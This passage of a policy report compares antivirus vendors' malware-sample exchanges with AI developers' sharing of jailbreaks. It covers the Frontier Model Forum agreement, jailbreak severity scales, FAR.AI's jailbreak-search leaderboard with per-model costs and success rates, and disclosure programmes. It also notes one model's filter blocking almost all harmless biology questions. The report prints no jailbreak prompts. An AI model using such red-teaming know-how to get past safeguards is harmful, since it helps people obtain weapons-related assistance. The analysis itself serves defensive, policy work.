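A higher α means less noise and less privacy. At α = 2, p is about 0.88, so the software flips about 92 of the 768 bits. If two services separately fingerprint the same prompt, a bit differs when exactly one of them flips it, so the two fingerprints differ in about 768 × 2 × 0.88 × 0.12 ≈ 160 bits. Two random fingerprints differ in about 384. A service has to choose a threshold between these numbers and treat two prompts as related when their fingerprints differ in fewer bits than that.

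The table uses the same F1 score as the studies of malware classifiers to show how noise affected the matching of completely reworded attacks.

| α | Bits flipped, out of 768 | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 336 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 207 | 0.80 |
| 1.5 | 140 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 92 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 36 | 0.95 |

SimHash, an older fingerprinting method, scored 0.77 on the same attacks. The new method is a large improvement, but the test contained equal numbers of related and unrelated pairs. At α = 2, the new method found 95% of the related pairs and 92% of its matches were correct, so it wrongly matched about 8% of the unrelated pairs. At that rate, comparing one attack with 100,000 harmless prompts would produce about 8,000 false matches. A stricter threshold would reduce this number but miss more reworded attacks.

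Gill and colleagues also tested the method on collections of up to 100,000 prompts, most of them from ordinary conversations. They ranked the prompts by similarity to a known attack instead of using a threshold. The method found the right match 79.2% of the time, about 93% as often as a version without the privacy protection. This could help an analyst decide which prompts to examine first, but it is not reliable enough for automatic blocking. GPT-4o wrote the reworded attacks, so the results may differ when people deliberately try to avoid a match.

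The privacy guarantee at α = 2 applies to each bit separately and is much weaker for all 768 bits together. A company would still need to consider what someone could learn from a fingerprint before sending it to a competitor.

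## How antivirus vendors exchange samples

Antivirus vendors have shared malware samples with their competitors since around 1990 because each vendor sees only part of what attackers release. In the University of Michigan tests, for example, ten products together detected far more new malware than the average product did alone. A vendor that gets a sample from a competitor may be able to write a signature before the malware reaches its own customers.

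### From a researchers' club to VirusTotal

One of the earliest exchanges was a club called CARO, the Computer Antivirus Research Organisation. It started on 10 December 1990 with fewer than ten members and had nearly 30 by August 1994. *CARO* (Skulason, 1994) describes a group that met to drink beer, try Chinese restaurants and swap viruses. Skulason, a founding member, had watched several antivirus organisations with more formal structures fail, and thought CARO worked better because it had no fees, charter or official registration.

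CARO's members joined as individuals, although many worked for competing vendors. Researchers who changed jobs remained members, and their old employers could not send replacements. Individual membership made it easier for people at companies with large legal departments to join. Some marketing departments disliked it because their technical staff were socializing with competitors.

At CARO meetings, one member brought a portable server, and the others connected their laptops to upload their latest virus samples and download everyone else's. Between meetings, they wrote to each other on closed mailing lists. Vendors often had different names for the same virus, so a committee of three chose an official name for each new virus, but CARO could only encourage vendors to use it.

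A live virus can do serious damage in the wrong hands, so CARO chose its members carefully. Any member could veto an applicant. An application also failed if too many members abstained, which usually happened when few of them knew the applicant. CARO turned away virus authors and people who only wanted to collect viruses. Skulason admits there may be "a grain of truth" in the complaint that CARO was elitist.

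The same caution made it hard for newcomers to get samples long afterwards. Harley, Myers and Willems (2010) note that people outside the "circle of trust" who wanted to test antivirus products had always struggled to get access to the vendors' exchanges. Researchers usually told them to use the EICAR test file, a harmless file that scanners are designed to detect.

CARO also helped with the WildList, which the antivirus researcher Joe Wells started in July 1993. Researchers knew of thousands of viruses by then, but Wells noticed that only a small percentage were infecting ordinary users' computers. He asked experts around the world what they were seeing and published the results every month. A virus counted as "in the wild" if at least two of them reported it, according to Virus Bulletin's *WildLists*. Wells did much of this work on three computers in his bedroom, according to the Los Angeles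 Times' *Cyberspace Sherlocks Hunt Virus Vandals*, and deliberately infected one of them to see what each virus did.

Product testers adopted the WildList and expected a good scanner to detect everything on it. A vendor that lacked a sample of a listed virus could therefore fail a test, which gave it another reason to exchange samples. Bontchev complains in *The WildList* that the list did not always identify viruses exactly and depended on the competence of its reporters. A monthly list also became too slow as the number of samples grew. Kaspersky notes that new malware may well spread before anyone adds it to the list.

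Vendors also swapped samples with each other privately, and they still run shared exchanges. One is the Real-Time Threat List of the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), an industry body that sets standards for antivirus tests. AMTSO (2025) reports that it receives about 75,000 new samples a month from vendors, independent researchers and national computer-emergency teams. Around 30% of the new threats appear there first, according to data from AMTSO's members. But the exchange carries well under 1% of the new malicious programs that AV-TEST counts.

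The scanning website VirusTotal, which started in 2004, let anyone contribute samples. Vendors provided their scanners and in return received the files that people uploaded. They no longer had to know or trust the person who had found the malware. This brought in far more samples than a closed group could collect, but a vendor might know nothing about where a file had come from.

### What vendors share and what they keep

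A vendor can share malware without revealing how its own product detects it. The table shows what usually passes between competitors.

| Information | Do vendors exchange it? | What another vendor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| The malicious file | Yes, through private exchanges and VirusTotal | Analyse the file and write its own signature |
| A hash or the address of a malicious website | Yes, often automatically and in large numbers | Block that exact file or address |
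| Context, such as what the malware does when it runs | Often | Look for the same behaviour in other files |
| A verdict, such as "malicious", or a family name | Yes, VirusTotal shows verdicts from many scanners | Decide which files to examine first |
| Signatures and other detection logic | Not usually, but some vendors sell licences for their scanning engines | Use the engine in its own product |
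| Information about customers and victims | Vendors try to leave it out | Very little, in most cases |

The file is the most useful thing vendors exchange because the recipient can check it. A verdict contains only another vendor's conclusion, which may be wrong.

Detection logic is part of what antivirus vendors sell. A 2015 Reuters story, reprinted by Lincoln Daily News, reports that vendors swapped malware samples but licensed their detection engines to each other.

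Vendors can usually share samples without customer data because the attacker wrote the malicious file. The main exceptions are infected documents, which may contain a customer's confidential text. The Cyber Threat Alliance, a non-profit through which security companies share information about attacks, prohibits its members from sharing personal data. Daniel (2025), who runs the Alliance, argues in *The Case for Reauthorizing CISA 2015* that defenders generally don't need personal data, although people disagree about whether a computer's internet address counts as personal.

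### Rules against free-riding

A vendor could save money by taking its competitors' samples and giving nothing back. Suppose ten vendors each find 100 new malicious files a day, and no two find the same ones. If they all share, each has 1,000 files. If one vendor stops contributing but still receives the others' files, it has 1,000 while its competitors have only 900. That advantage gives the others a reason to stop too. If they all stop, each has only the 100 files it found itself.

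An exchange can prevent this by sending files only to companies that contribute. The vendor that stops sharing then has only its own 100 files, while its nine competitors each have 900. Real vendors find many of the same files, so they gain less from sharing than in this example, but a company that keeps its samples to itself still loses access to everyone else's.

#### VirusTotal's 2016 policy

By 2016, a growing number of start-ups were using VirusTotal's data without contributing anything, according to The Register (2016). Some could use the older vendors' verdicts while competing with them for customers. In May 2016, VirusTotal's *Maintaining a healthy community* (2016) announced that a company selling a scanner would have to add it to the public website to keep receiving other scanners' verdicts through VirusTotal's automatic service. New scanners also needed a certification or an independent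 review that followed AMTSO's standards.

The policy required companies to contribute a scanner rather than samples, since the public already supplied samples. In return, each company's competitors could now see its verdicts too. This also exposed scanners that performed badly, although VirusTotal told users not to compare products this way because some detection features may not work on its servers.

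SecurityWeek's *VirusTotal Policy Change Rocks Anti-Malware Industry* reports that the change worsened a dispute between traditional vendors and newer companies that sold "next-generation" products. At least some of the newer companies accepted the condition. According to VirusTotal (2017), Cybereason, which used machine learning to detect malware, added its scanner to the service in November 2017 and had the testing company SE Labs review it.

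#### The Cyber Threat Alliance's minimum contribution

The Cyber Threat Alliance began in 2014 as a handshake agreement between competitors Palo Alto Networks, Fortinet, McAfee and Symantec, and became a non-profit in 2017. *Cyber Threat Alliance Welcomes Seceon as Newest Member* (Jarvis, 2026) lists six founding companies and 33 other members as of November 2026.

Members mainly exchange indicators of compromise, which are traces that suggest an attack, such as the hash of a malicious file or the address of a server that controls malware. Every member has to provide a certain amount of this information each week. Jenkins, in *Trust us, information sharing can work. Here’s how we’re doing it*, explains the rules that go with this minimum:

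1. An algorithm scores each submission. It gives more credit for recent information and for useful context, such as the technique the attacker used.
2. The system labels each submission with the name of the company that sent it.
3. Members that contribute enough get access to everything the others have shared.

Without the scoring, a company could meet its minimum with a long list of old hashes. The labels discourage careless submissions, since competitors can see who made a mistake. Neither rule stops a company from holding back its most valuable discoveries, and Jenkins, who was the Alliance's chief analytic officer, acknowledges that members don't share everything.

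Jenkins reported that members shared more than 3.5 million indicators a month, but this figure is several years old. Brown wrote in *As the Frontier Scales, Shared Intelligence Matters More* (2026) that one member, Trinity Cyber, was contributing several thousand a week. The number of indicators is a poor measure of the protection they provide, because one piece of malware can account for thousands of hashes.

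AMTSO has a similar rule for its exchange. It encourages members to submit at least 200 malicious samples a day to get full access, and contacts those whose samples are of little value. A member that met this target would submit about 6,000 samples a month, so if each of the 75,000 monthly samples counts towards only one member's total, no more than about a dozen members can be meeting it. A minimum that keeps out free-riders can also keep out small companies with few samples to offer.

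### Copied mistakes

Vendors that share verdicts can spread errors as well as detections. Kaspersky showed this in an experiment published in 2010. It created 20 harmless programs, added false detections for ten of them to its own scanner and uploaded the files to VirusTotal. Ten days later, up to 14 other vendors were detecting files that Kaspersky had falsely flagged.

ESET (2010), a competitor that had not copied the detections, called the experiment "a little suspect" and noted that several vendors had flagged only one or two of the files. But an earlier test had produced a similar result. A German computer magazine had created a clean file, asked Kaspersky to add a false detection for it, and uploaded it to VirusTotal. Some months later, more than 20 scanners flagged it, according to Kalkuhl (2010), a Kaspersky analyst.

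The vendors may have copied Kaspersky unintentionally. When a company receives more files than its analysts can read, an automatic system may add a detection once enough competitors have flagged the file. Panda Security said false positives that spread from one vendor to the next were a problem for the whole industry, including Kaspersky.

Agreement between scanners is good evidence only if they reach their verdicts independently. Suppose ten scanners each wrongly flag 1% of harmless files, and a vendor adds a detection when at least three of them agree. If the scanners make their mistakes independently, this happens to about one harmless file in 9,000:

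P(at least 3 of 10) ≈ 120 × 0.01³ × 0.99⁷ ≈ 0.00011

The 120 is the number of ways to choose three scanners from ten. The chance that four or more agree is too small to change the result much. If nine of the scanners copy the tenth, all ten are wrong about the same files, and the vendor adds a false detection for one harmless file in 100. That is about 90 times as many false positives, even though every scanner is as accurate as before.

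Kalkuhl argued that the copying was a symptom of how testers compared products. A tester who collects files that several scanners flag may include some harmless ones by mistake. A vendor that correctly does not flag these then scores worse than one that copied the error. In its 2016 policy, VirusTotal told vendors not to turn other companies' verdicts into signatures without first checking the files.

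### Poisoned samples

In August 2015, Reuters reported a much more serious accusation from former Kaspersky employees, who said the company had secretly tried to make its competitors' products flag harmless files. Microsoft and AVG were among the alleged targets. According to Security Affairs' *Kaspersky accused of sabotage to harm competitors*, the employees said a team had studied how rival products worked to find ways to deceive them. They claimed this had gone on for more than ten years and peaked between 2009 and 2013.

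In *Did Kaspersky Fake Malware?*, Schneier quotes the employees' description of one technique. Kaspersky's engineers supposedly took an important program found on many computers, inserted malicious code and sent the altered file to VirusTotal anonymously. Competitors would then add a detection for it. If the altered file was similar enough to the original, their scanners might flag the original too and delete it from customers' computers.

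This kind of attack is harder to stop than the false verdicts in Kaspersky's experiment. An analyst who examined one of Kaspersky's files would find nothing wrong with it, but the altered program contains malicious code, so an analyst would correctly call it malware. The mistake comes later, when the vendor takes its signature from a part of the file that also appears in the clean version. The usual test of new signatures on clean software can catch this, but only if the vendor's collection includes the original program.

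Kaspersky denied the accusation and said that an unknown third party had attacked it in a similar way in November 2012. The public evidence against the company is mainly what the former employees told Reuters, which is too little to establish that Kaspersky was responsible. But the employees and the company agree that somebody was using altered files to cause false positives, which matters for anyone setting up an exchange.

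VirusTotal was an easy route for poisoned files because people could upload them anonymously. A member of the Cyber Threat Alliance would have to put its name to each submission and could lose its competitors' trust if it sent a poisoned file. Naming the sender doesn't stop a member from unknowingly passing on a poisoned file it received, so vendors still have to check what they receive.

### How much shared information covers

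Threat-intelligence feeds are regularly updated lists of threat indicators that a company can buy or download. *Reading the Tea Leaves* (Li, Dunn and colleagues, 2019) compared 47 feeds of internet addresses and 8 feeds of file hashes. Most had little in common, even when they were supposed to cover the same kind of threat.

Expensive feeds had the same problem. *A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) compared two leading commercial providers and found almost no overlap between their indicators. Even for the 22 groups of attackers that both providers said they tracked, an average of only 2.5% to 4.0% of indicators appeared in both feeds. When both providers listed the same indicator, one listed it about a month after the other on average.

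A small overlap can mean that each provider misses most of what attackers do. Suppose two feeds each list 1,000 of a group's servers and have 40 in common. If each feed is a random selection, the second contains about 4% of the servers, because it contains 4% of those in the first. The estimated total is then:

1,000 × 1,000 / 40 = 25,000 servers

Even together, the two feeds would list fewer than 2,000 of them. But real feeds are not random selections. If one provider's customers are mostly in Europe and the other's are mostly in Asia, the feeds may overlap little even though each covers its own region well. The true coverage could therefore be much higher than 4%.

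These results give vendors a good reason to share, since each company probably has information that the others lack. They also show that a company can't assume that subscribing to a feed or two protects it well. Bouwman and colleagues interviewed 14 professionals who used paid feeds and found that poor coverage bothered them less than one might expect. They cared more about saving their analysts' time and were willing to pay for a shorter list with fewer irrelevant entries and better explanations.

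Both studies looked at lists that providers offer to customers, so they don't measure how much vendors gain from exchanging samples with each other. Jenkins says Alliance members can turn shared indicators into protection for customers around the world within minutes, often before attackers know anyone has discovered them. This is plausible because the exchange is largely automatic, but Jenkins was describing his own organisation and gave no comparison with companies outside it.

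### Why competitors kept sharing

Antivirus vendors had reason to share samples because a virus that infected one company's customers could infect another's the next day, and a vendor gained little from letting it spread. Companies that received the same sample could still compete on how quickly they released a signature, how many false positives it caused and how much it slowed the customer's computer.

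Competition made security companies more reluctant to share information about attackers than to share samples. Whitbey (2026), in *Happy 9th Anniversary, CTA*, recalls that when the Alliance began, companies closely guarded what they knew about attackers, and direct competitors almost never worked together. Whitbey works for Palo Alto Networks, one of the founders, and may exaggerate how new cooperation was, since vendors had long exchanged samples. But a report on who is behind an attack and how they operate takes much more work to produce than a captured file, and a company can use it to attract customers. This probably explains why vendors began sharing samples long before they were willing to share such reports.

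*How Threat Sharing Hones Your Competitive Edge*, published by AVAR, an Asian association of antivirus researchers, suggests that each company should share what it can produce more easily than others. For instance, a vendor with many customers in Brazil could contribute samples of Brazilian malware and rely on other vendors for samples from Japan.

The samples were also fairly safe to exchange. A malicious file does nothing until someone runs it, and a laboratory can run it on an isolated computer. The attacker already has the file, so sending it to another laboratory gives the attacker nothing new. The file can still cause harm if it reaches someone who would release it, which is why CARO chose its members so carefully.

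Personal trust helped even after much of the exchange became automatic. Members of the Alliance meet regularly, and as they got to know each other, they began to share reports on new attacks, usually 24 to 72 hours before publishing them. Jenkins says members usually help with each other's research, though they could easily publish a competitor's discovery first. By the time he wrote, they had shared more than 215 reports and blog posts this way.

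#### Legal cover

Companies that share information with competitors may worry about antitrust law, which restricts cooperation that could reduce competition, and about being sued over what they have shared. According to Daniel, lawyers in the United States often advised companies against sharing for these reasons. Congress responded with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 allows companies to share technical information about cyber threats with each other and with the government. It protects them from antitrust and other liability if they follow its rules, which include removing personal information first (Congressional Research Service, *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015*, 2026). Companies can use the act's definitions instead of negotiating new ones for every agreement. Members of the Cyber Threat Alliance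 also use the act to decide what they may discuss. They can talk about threats but not prices or future products.

Privacy groups feared that the act would give the government more personal data. Congress therefore limited the act to technical information, such as malware files and malicious domain names, and restricted how the government could use that information. In January 2024, government inspectors reported no significant privacy problems.

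The act expired on 30 September 2025, and Congress has since renewed it only for short periods, letting it lapse between some of them. It is due to expire again on 11 December 2026 (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). The House of Representatives has included a ten-year extension in its version of the annual defence bill, but the Senate has not. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, will support a long extension only if Congress also restricts government efforts to influence what people say on social media.

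Before the act expired, Daniel warned that a lapse would reduce sharing. A year later, he told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). He thought the uncertainty might have discouraged other organisations from starting to share or from sharing more. CARO and VirusTotal both began long before the act, so antivirus vendors didn't need it to exchange samples. The act may matter more to companies that have no such tradition and whose lawyers have to approve the first exchange.

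The act does not specifically address AI. Daniel believes its definitions could already cover much of what companies need to share about AI, but would like Congress to add terms such as "distillation attack", which means copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers.

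## What AI developers share about jailbreaks

Six large AI developers have exchanged jailbreaks through the Frontier Model Forum since signing an agreement in March 2025. The Forum has published very little about what they share.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

When the Forum started in July 2023, its mandate included setting up secure ways to share information about AI risks. It first arranged briefings on work members had already published. For example, it helped notify researchers at other member companies about several jailbreaking vulnerabilities Anthropic had described. It also spent about a year working with members' experts and lawyers to decide what the companies could share and what legal protection they needed.

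The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories of information:

- **Vulnerabilities**, such as jailbreaks and data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the examples a model learns from.
- **Threats**, such as who is trying to break into or manipulate a model, how they do it and what traces they leave.
- **Capabilities of concern**, such as a model's ability to help develop biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks or act autonomously.

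Antivirus vendors exchange similar information about vulnerabilities and threats through malware samples and reports on attackers. They have no close equivalent of the capabilities category, because a scanner doesn't become more dangerous as it improves.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as participants in the information-sharing agreement. The agreement covers only serious risks to national security and public safety, so a jailbreak that helps people write spam would probably fall outside it. Participants may use what they receive only to make AI safer and more secure. For instance, a company can test its own safeguards with a competitor's jailbreak or generate training examples to close a known gap.

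Even a small exchange of jailbreaks could be useful if developers are allowed to generate more examples from what they receive. While an antivirus vendor can use one hash to block only one file, a developer that receives one jailbreak from a competitor can generate variants of it and retrain a classifier on them, as Peng and colleagues did in their experiment.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, published in February 2026, reports that members have exchanged whole repositories of jailbreaks, as well as improved safety protocols. They have also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for dual-use questions in biology and cybersecurity. The Forum says the exchange has improved members' safeguards, but gives no examples or measurements that would let an outsider judge by how much.

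### What the agreement leaves out

The Forum publishes no figures on how much its members share, so outsiders cannot tell how many jailbreaks they have exchanged. AMTSO does report how many malware samples its exchange receives each month.

The Forum's documents also describe collections of jailbreaks and written protocols, not an automatic feed of attacks as they happen. Members of the Cyber Threat Alliance can use a competitor's report to update their own protections within minutes. If a new jailbreak appears in Claude's traffic, nothing the Forum has published suggests that OpenAI would receive it in time to update its filter the same day. Such a feed would be harder for AI developers to build than it was for antivirus vendors, because prompts contain private information and reworded jailbreaks have no stable identifier.

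Many developers remain outside the agreement, including SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), which makes the Grok models, and the Chinese companies behind the leading open-weight models. In February 2026, the Forum planned to try sharing with other frontier developers, and it was still working on this in May. The agreement is voluntary, and the Forum mentions no minimum contribution like those antivirus exchanges use to deter free-riders. With only six members, each may be able to see who contributes little, but that will become harder as the group grows.

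Amazon's and Anthropic's membership in the Forum also did not prevent the dispute over Claude Fable 5. Anthropic learned what Amazon's technique was, but Anthropic and the government could not agree on how serious it was and had no common standard for judging it.

### Grading the severity of a jailbreak

Software companies use a standard called the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) to rate ordinary security flaws from 0 to 10, which helps them decide what to fix first. When Anthropic restored access to Fable 5, it proposed a comparable scale for jailbreaks. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* considers what the designers of that scale can learn from two decades of experience with CVSS.

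Anthropic published the details of its draft, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, in July 2026, after working on it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies. A reviewer scores each jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | Question | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take attackers beyond the tools they already have? | Existing tools can do the same | The model does expert-level work, or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences |
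| Breadth | On how many targets, tasks or kinds of attack does it work? | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much work does it take to turn the known technique into an attack? | The user needs a lot of skill with language models | The model does most of the work |
| Discoverability | How easily could an attacker obtain the technique? | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential | It is already public |

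The reviewer adds up the scores to find the level, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below it. The reviewer can then raise the level but not lower it. They might raise it if the developer has no quick way to fix the problem, or if a narrow jailbreak has revealed a major unknown flaw in widely used software.

Capability gain matters most, because a jailbreak that scores zero on it is rated CJS-0 regardless of its other scores. In Anthropic's example, a jailbreak that led a model to the Log4Shell software flaw would have scored high on capability gain just before the flaw's disclosure in 2021. Today the same jailbreak would be rated CJS-0, even if it were public and anyone could use it.

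This rule keeps developers from treating harmless discoveries as emergencies, but it also makes a jailbreak's score depend on other companies' safeguards, because attackers' existing tools include other companies' models. If a competitor releases an equally capable model with weak safeguards, a jailbreak of the better-protected model adds less to what attackers can already do, and its score falls. Each developer could then cite the other's model as a reason not to worry. Anthropic made a version of this argument about Amazon's jailbreak, with some justification.

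Because discoverability is one axis of severity, a jailbreak can also become more severe as soon as somebody publishes it. A developer that has promised a response time for each severity level would need to keep watching for publication after the first assessment.

Other proposed scales measure things that Anthropic's axes leave out. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* scores a technique higher if it works on more models and more companies' products. An exchange probably needs this information most, since it determines who needs a warning. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, also considers depth, meaning whether a jailbreak works only for a single question, throughout a conversation, or during long agentic tasks.

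In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum also proposed a system for rating jailbreaks. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, compares it with CVSS and reports that it considers capability gain, scope and how easily attackers can use the jailbreak. These criteria closely resemble three of Anthropic's axes, as one might expect, since Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google all belong to the Forum.

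Such a scale will help only if different people give the same jailbreak about the same score. Developers could test this by having several companies and a government laboratory independently grade the same jailbreaks. Without that test, a dispute like the one over Fable 5 could become a dispute about the score.

### FAR.AI's comparison of four models

A severity scale rates one jailbreak at a time. FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation in Berkeley, instead compared how easily an attacker could find a jailbreak for different companies' models in *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from published research, code repositories and online forums. An attacker can combine these in more than 100 million ways. The researchers tested 1,000 random combinations and another 500 put together by an experienced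 red-teamer.

They used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. To save money, they first tried each combination on eight requests per domain. If it worked on at least half, they tried it on another 24, and if it again worked on at least half, they ran it on all 72. They called a jailbreak universal if it succeeded on at least 54 of the 72 requests (75%) in at least one domain.

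This table shows the results for the newest models tested in July 2026:

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

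About 6% of the random combinations were universal jailbreaks for Grok, compared with 77% of the expert's combinations. In cybersecurity alone, random search could find a universal jailbreak for Grok for about $24.

The $14,000 figure is a statistical lower bound, since the researchers found no jailbreak whose cost they could measure. If 0.3% of random combinations worked against a model, 1,000 attempts would include at least one success about 95% of the time. After 1,000 failures, the true share is probably below 0.3%, so an attacker should expect to need more than 300 attempts and might never succeed. All the dollar figures assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so they are more useful for comparing models than as actual prices.

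The zeros for Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol are less reassuring than they look because the automatic graders Timm and colleagues used missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks that people had identified in a sample. At that rate, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%. In biology, where the graders missed 33%, even a jailbreak that always worked would score only about 67% on average. The miss rate probably varies between jailbreaks, but some techniques may have worked more often than the results show.

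FAR.AI also left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, which tend to work better against strong safeguards but cost more. Skilled attackers have broken both models that did well. CNAS reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found a jailbreak for Fable within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. Other researchers have found a universal jailbreak that made GPT-5.6 Sol help with cyberattacks.

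The leaderboard measures only resistance to attack, so a model that refused every question would score perfectly. Fable's filter was still blocking almost all biology questions when FAR.AI tested it in mid-July, which must have helped its biology result. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), launched in December, introduces an index that also accounts for how often a model answers harmless requests.

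The models in FAR.AI's comparison are no longer the newest, but differences between developers remain. In November 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* put the chance that one jailbreak attempt would get help with chemical weapons at 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. FAR.AI's and Gray Swan's tests differ too much to show whether Google has caught up since July.

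### Why developers need to share defences

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's summary of the results, states that every weakness it found belonged to a known class of attack, and that other developers were already using defences against each one. A person could find some of the building blocks online in about 15 minutes.

The developers of the vulnerable models therefore had enough jailbreak samples. Google belongs to the Frontier Model Forum and could receive the jailbreaks that other members shared, but Gemini was still vulnerable to combinations of public techniques. Exchanging samples is enough for antivirus vendors because each can turn a sample into a signature. A developer with weak filters may benefit more from another company's training data, test sets or classifier design than from additional jailbreaks.

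Developers also have a stronger reason than antivirus vendors to help a weak competitor. A good scanner protects its user even if a neighbour has a poor one, but someone attacking language models can choose which company's model to use. If one model costs $58 to jailbreak and another costs $14,000, raising the second figure to $100,000 will not stop an attacker who can get the same help from the first.

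That argument depends on the two models being about equally capable. If the model behind Fable can do things that no competitor's model can, as US officials believed, an attacker who needs those abilities can't switch to Grok. The strongest model therefore still needs the strongest safeguards. Sharing safeguards with other developers matters most for dangerous abilities that several models already have.

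Some defences are easier to share than others. A list of rules for a classifier can be useful to any developer, but Anthropic's probe reads numbers inside a particular model, so another company would have to train its own. Strong filters require computing time and block some harmless requests, and a developer may accept a weaker filter to avoid annoying its customers. FAR.AI attributes the best results to more than a year of repeated testing and improvement. Another company would still have to do some of this work, though shared designs can shorten it.

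Grok shows that partial improvements are possible. The expert's combinations included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, the newer version had about as many as before or more.

If every developer used the same filter, one new jailbreak might work against all of their models. Antivirus vendors had a similar problem when they copied each other's false detections. Developers could reduce this risk by sharing examples and test results while continuing to train separate classifiers.

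### The dispute over reporting jailbreaks

The Forum's agreement covers what its members find or receive, but many jailbreaks come from people outside these companies. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue that these people often have no safe way to report them. Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks and Gleave runs FAR.AI, so both have direct experience of the existing reporting channels and would benefit from better ones.

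OpenAI and Anthropic pay researchers for jailbreaks that get their models to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Researchers have to apply, and those accepted sign a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic's terms forbid them to disclose a jailbreak without permission, even after the company has fixed it. The agreements also don't make clear whether someone who reports a jailbreak to one company may warn another whose model has the same weakness. This could keep the jailbreaks that work on the most models from reaching all the developers that need to fix them.

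Confidentiality is useful because attackers could use a jailbreak that is published before the developer fixes it. Software companies traditionally asked researchers to wait before publishing, typically for a few months. Researchers could still tell other affected companies privately in the meantime. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want AI developers to follow that practice. Full prompts and harmful answers would stay secret, but researchers could describe their work in general terms and inform governments.

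Anthropic has come close to this, but only for cybersecurity. Its programme for Fable 5 lets anyone submit a jailbreak without signing a confidentiality agreement. Researchers may publish after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic, and may report the same technique to other companies. The programme pays nothing for reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute its openness to the pressure Anthropic was under after the government's intervention. Even so, the programme shows that a developer can accept reports on these terms.

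Google, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google argues that such programmes are unsuitable for jailbreaks because fixing these problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", and asks users to report bad answers through its products. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave did so, they could mark an answer as unsafe but could not explain the technique that produced it, and Google did not acknowledge the report. SpaceXAI directs researchers to an email address. Barton-Cooper sent a universal jailbreak there in October 2025 and received only an automatic reply.

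Google is right that lasting protection takes a long time, and FAR.AI's own finding that the best safeguards took over a year to develop supports this. But a developer can often block a particular technique much sooner. Sangfor updates its classifier in about a day, and Anthropic trained one against Amazon's jailbreak within weeks. Google's argument justifies not promising a fix by a set date, but it is a poor reason to refuse detailed reports, because developers still need to know which techniques work now.

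Developers also grade the severity of the jailbreaks reported to them, usually by unpublished rules. They have an incentive to give low grades, because they like to advertise that nobody has found a universal jailbreak. A shared severity scale would help, but only if the developer publishes it and someone independent can review the grade. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an appeals process in which the company would have to publish how often it overrules an outside expert.

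### Obstacles to wider sharing

A jailbreak written by a red-teamer contains no customer's personal information, so a developer can share it with a competitor as freely as an antivirus vendor shares malware. Live traffic is harder to share because it consists of users' private conversations. This difference helps explain why the Forum's members exchange collections of jailbreaks first.

Competition law has not stopped the Forum's members from sharing information. The Forum says that its legal and technical arrangements comply with antitrust rules and protect members' intellectual property. The limits on how members can use shared information probably help, since a company can't use what it learns about a competitor's model to build a better product. A small developer without a large legal department may still hesitate to join.

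Liability is harder to deal with. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a record of a known risk could later help prove the developer negligent. A company may therefore prefer not to acknowledge a report. The Frontier Model Forum adds that companies will share less if doing so obliges them to file an official incident report, so it recommends keeping voluntary sharing separate from mandatory reporting. This would encourage companies to be open with each other, but it could also let them keep serious problems from regulators unless the law clearly defines which incidents they must report.

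Jailbreaks are more dangerous to share than most malware samples. Anyone who reads a working universal jailbreak can paste it into a chatbot and use it until the developer updates the filter, or indefinitely if it works on an open-weight model. The answers it produced may remain dangerous even after every developer has blocked the technique.

The risk of a leak grows with the number of recipients. Suppose each company has a 1% chance of leaking a shared collection in a given year, independently of the others. With six companies, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99^6, or about 6%. With 40, roughly the size of the Cyber Threat Alliance, it is about 33%. An exchange can reduce this risk by leaving out harmful answers and sending a jailbreak only to companies whose models it affects. FAR.AI took a similar approach when it gave developers a full report privately before publishing a redacted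 version.

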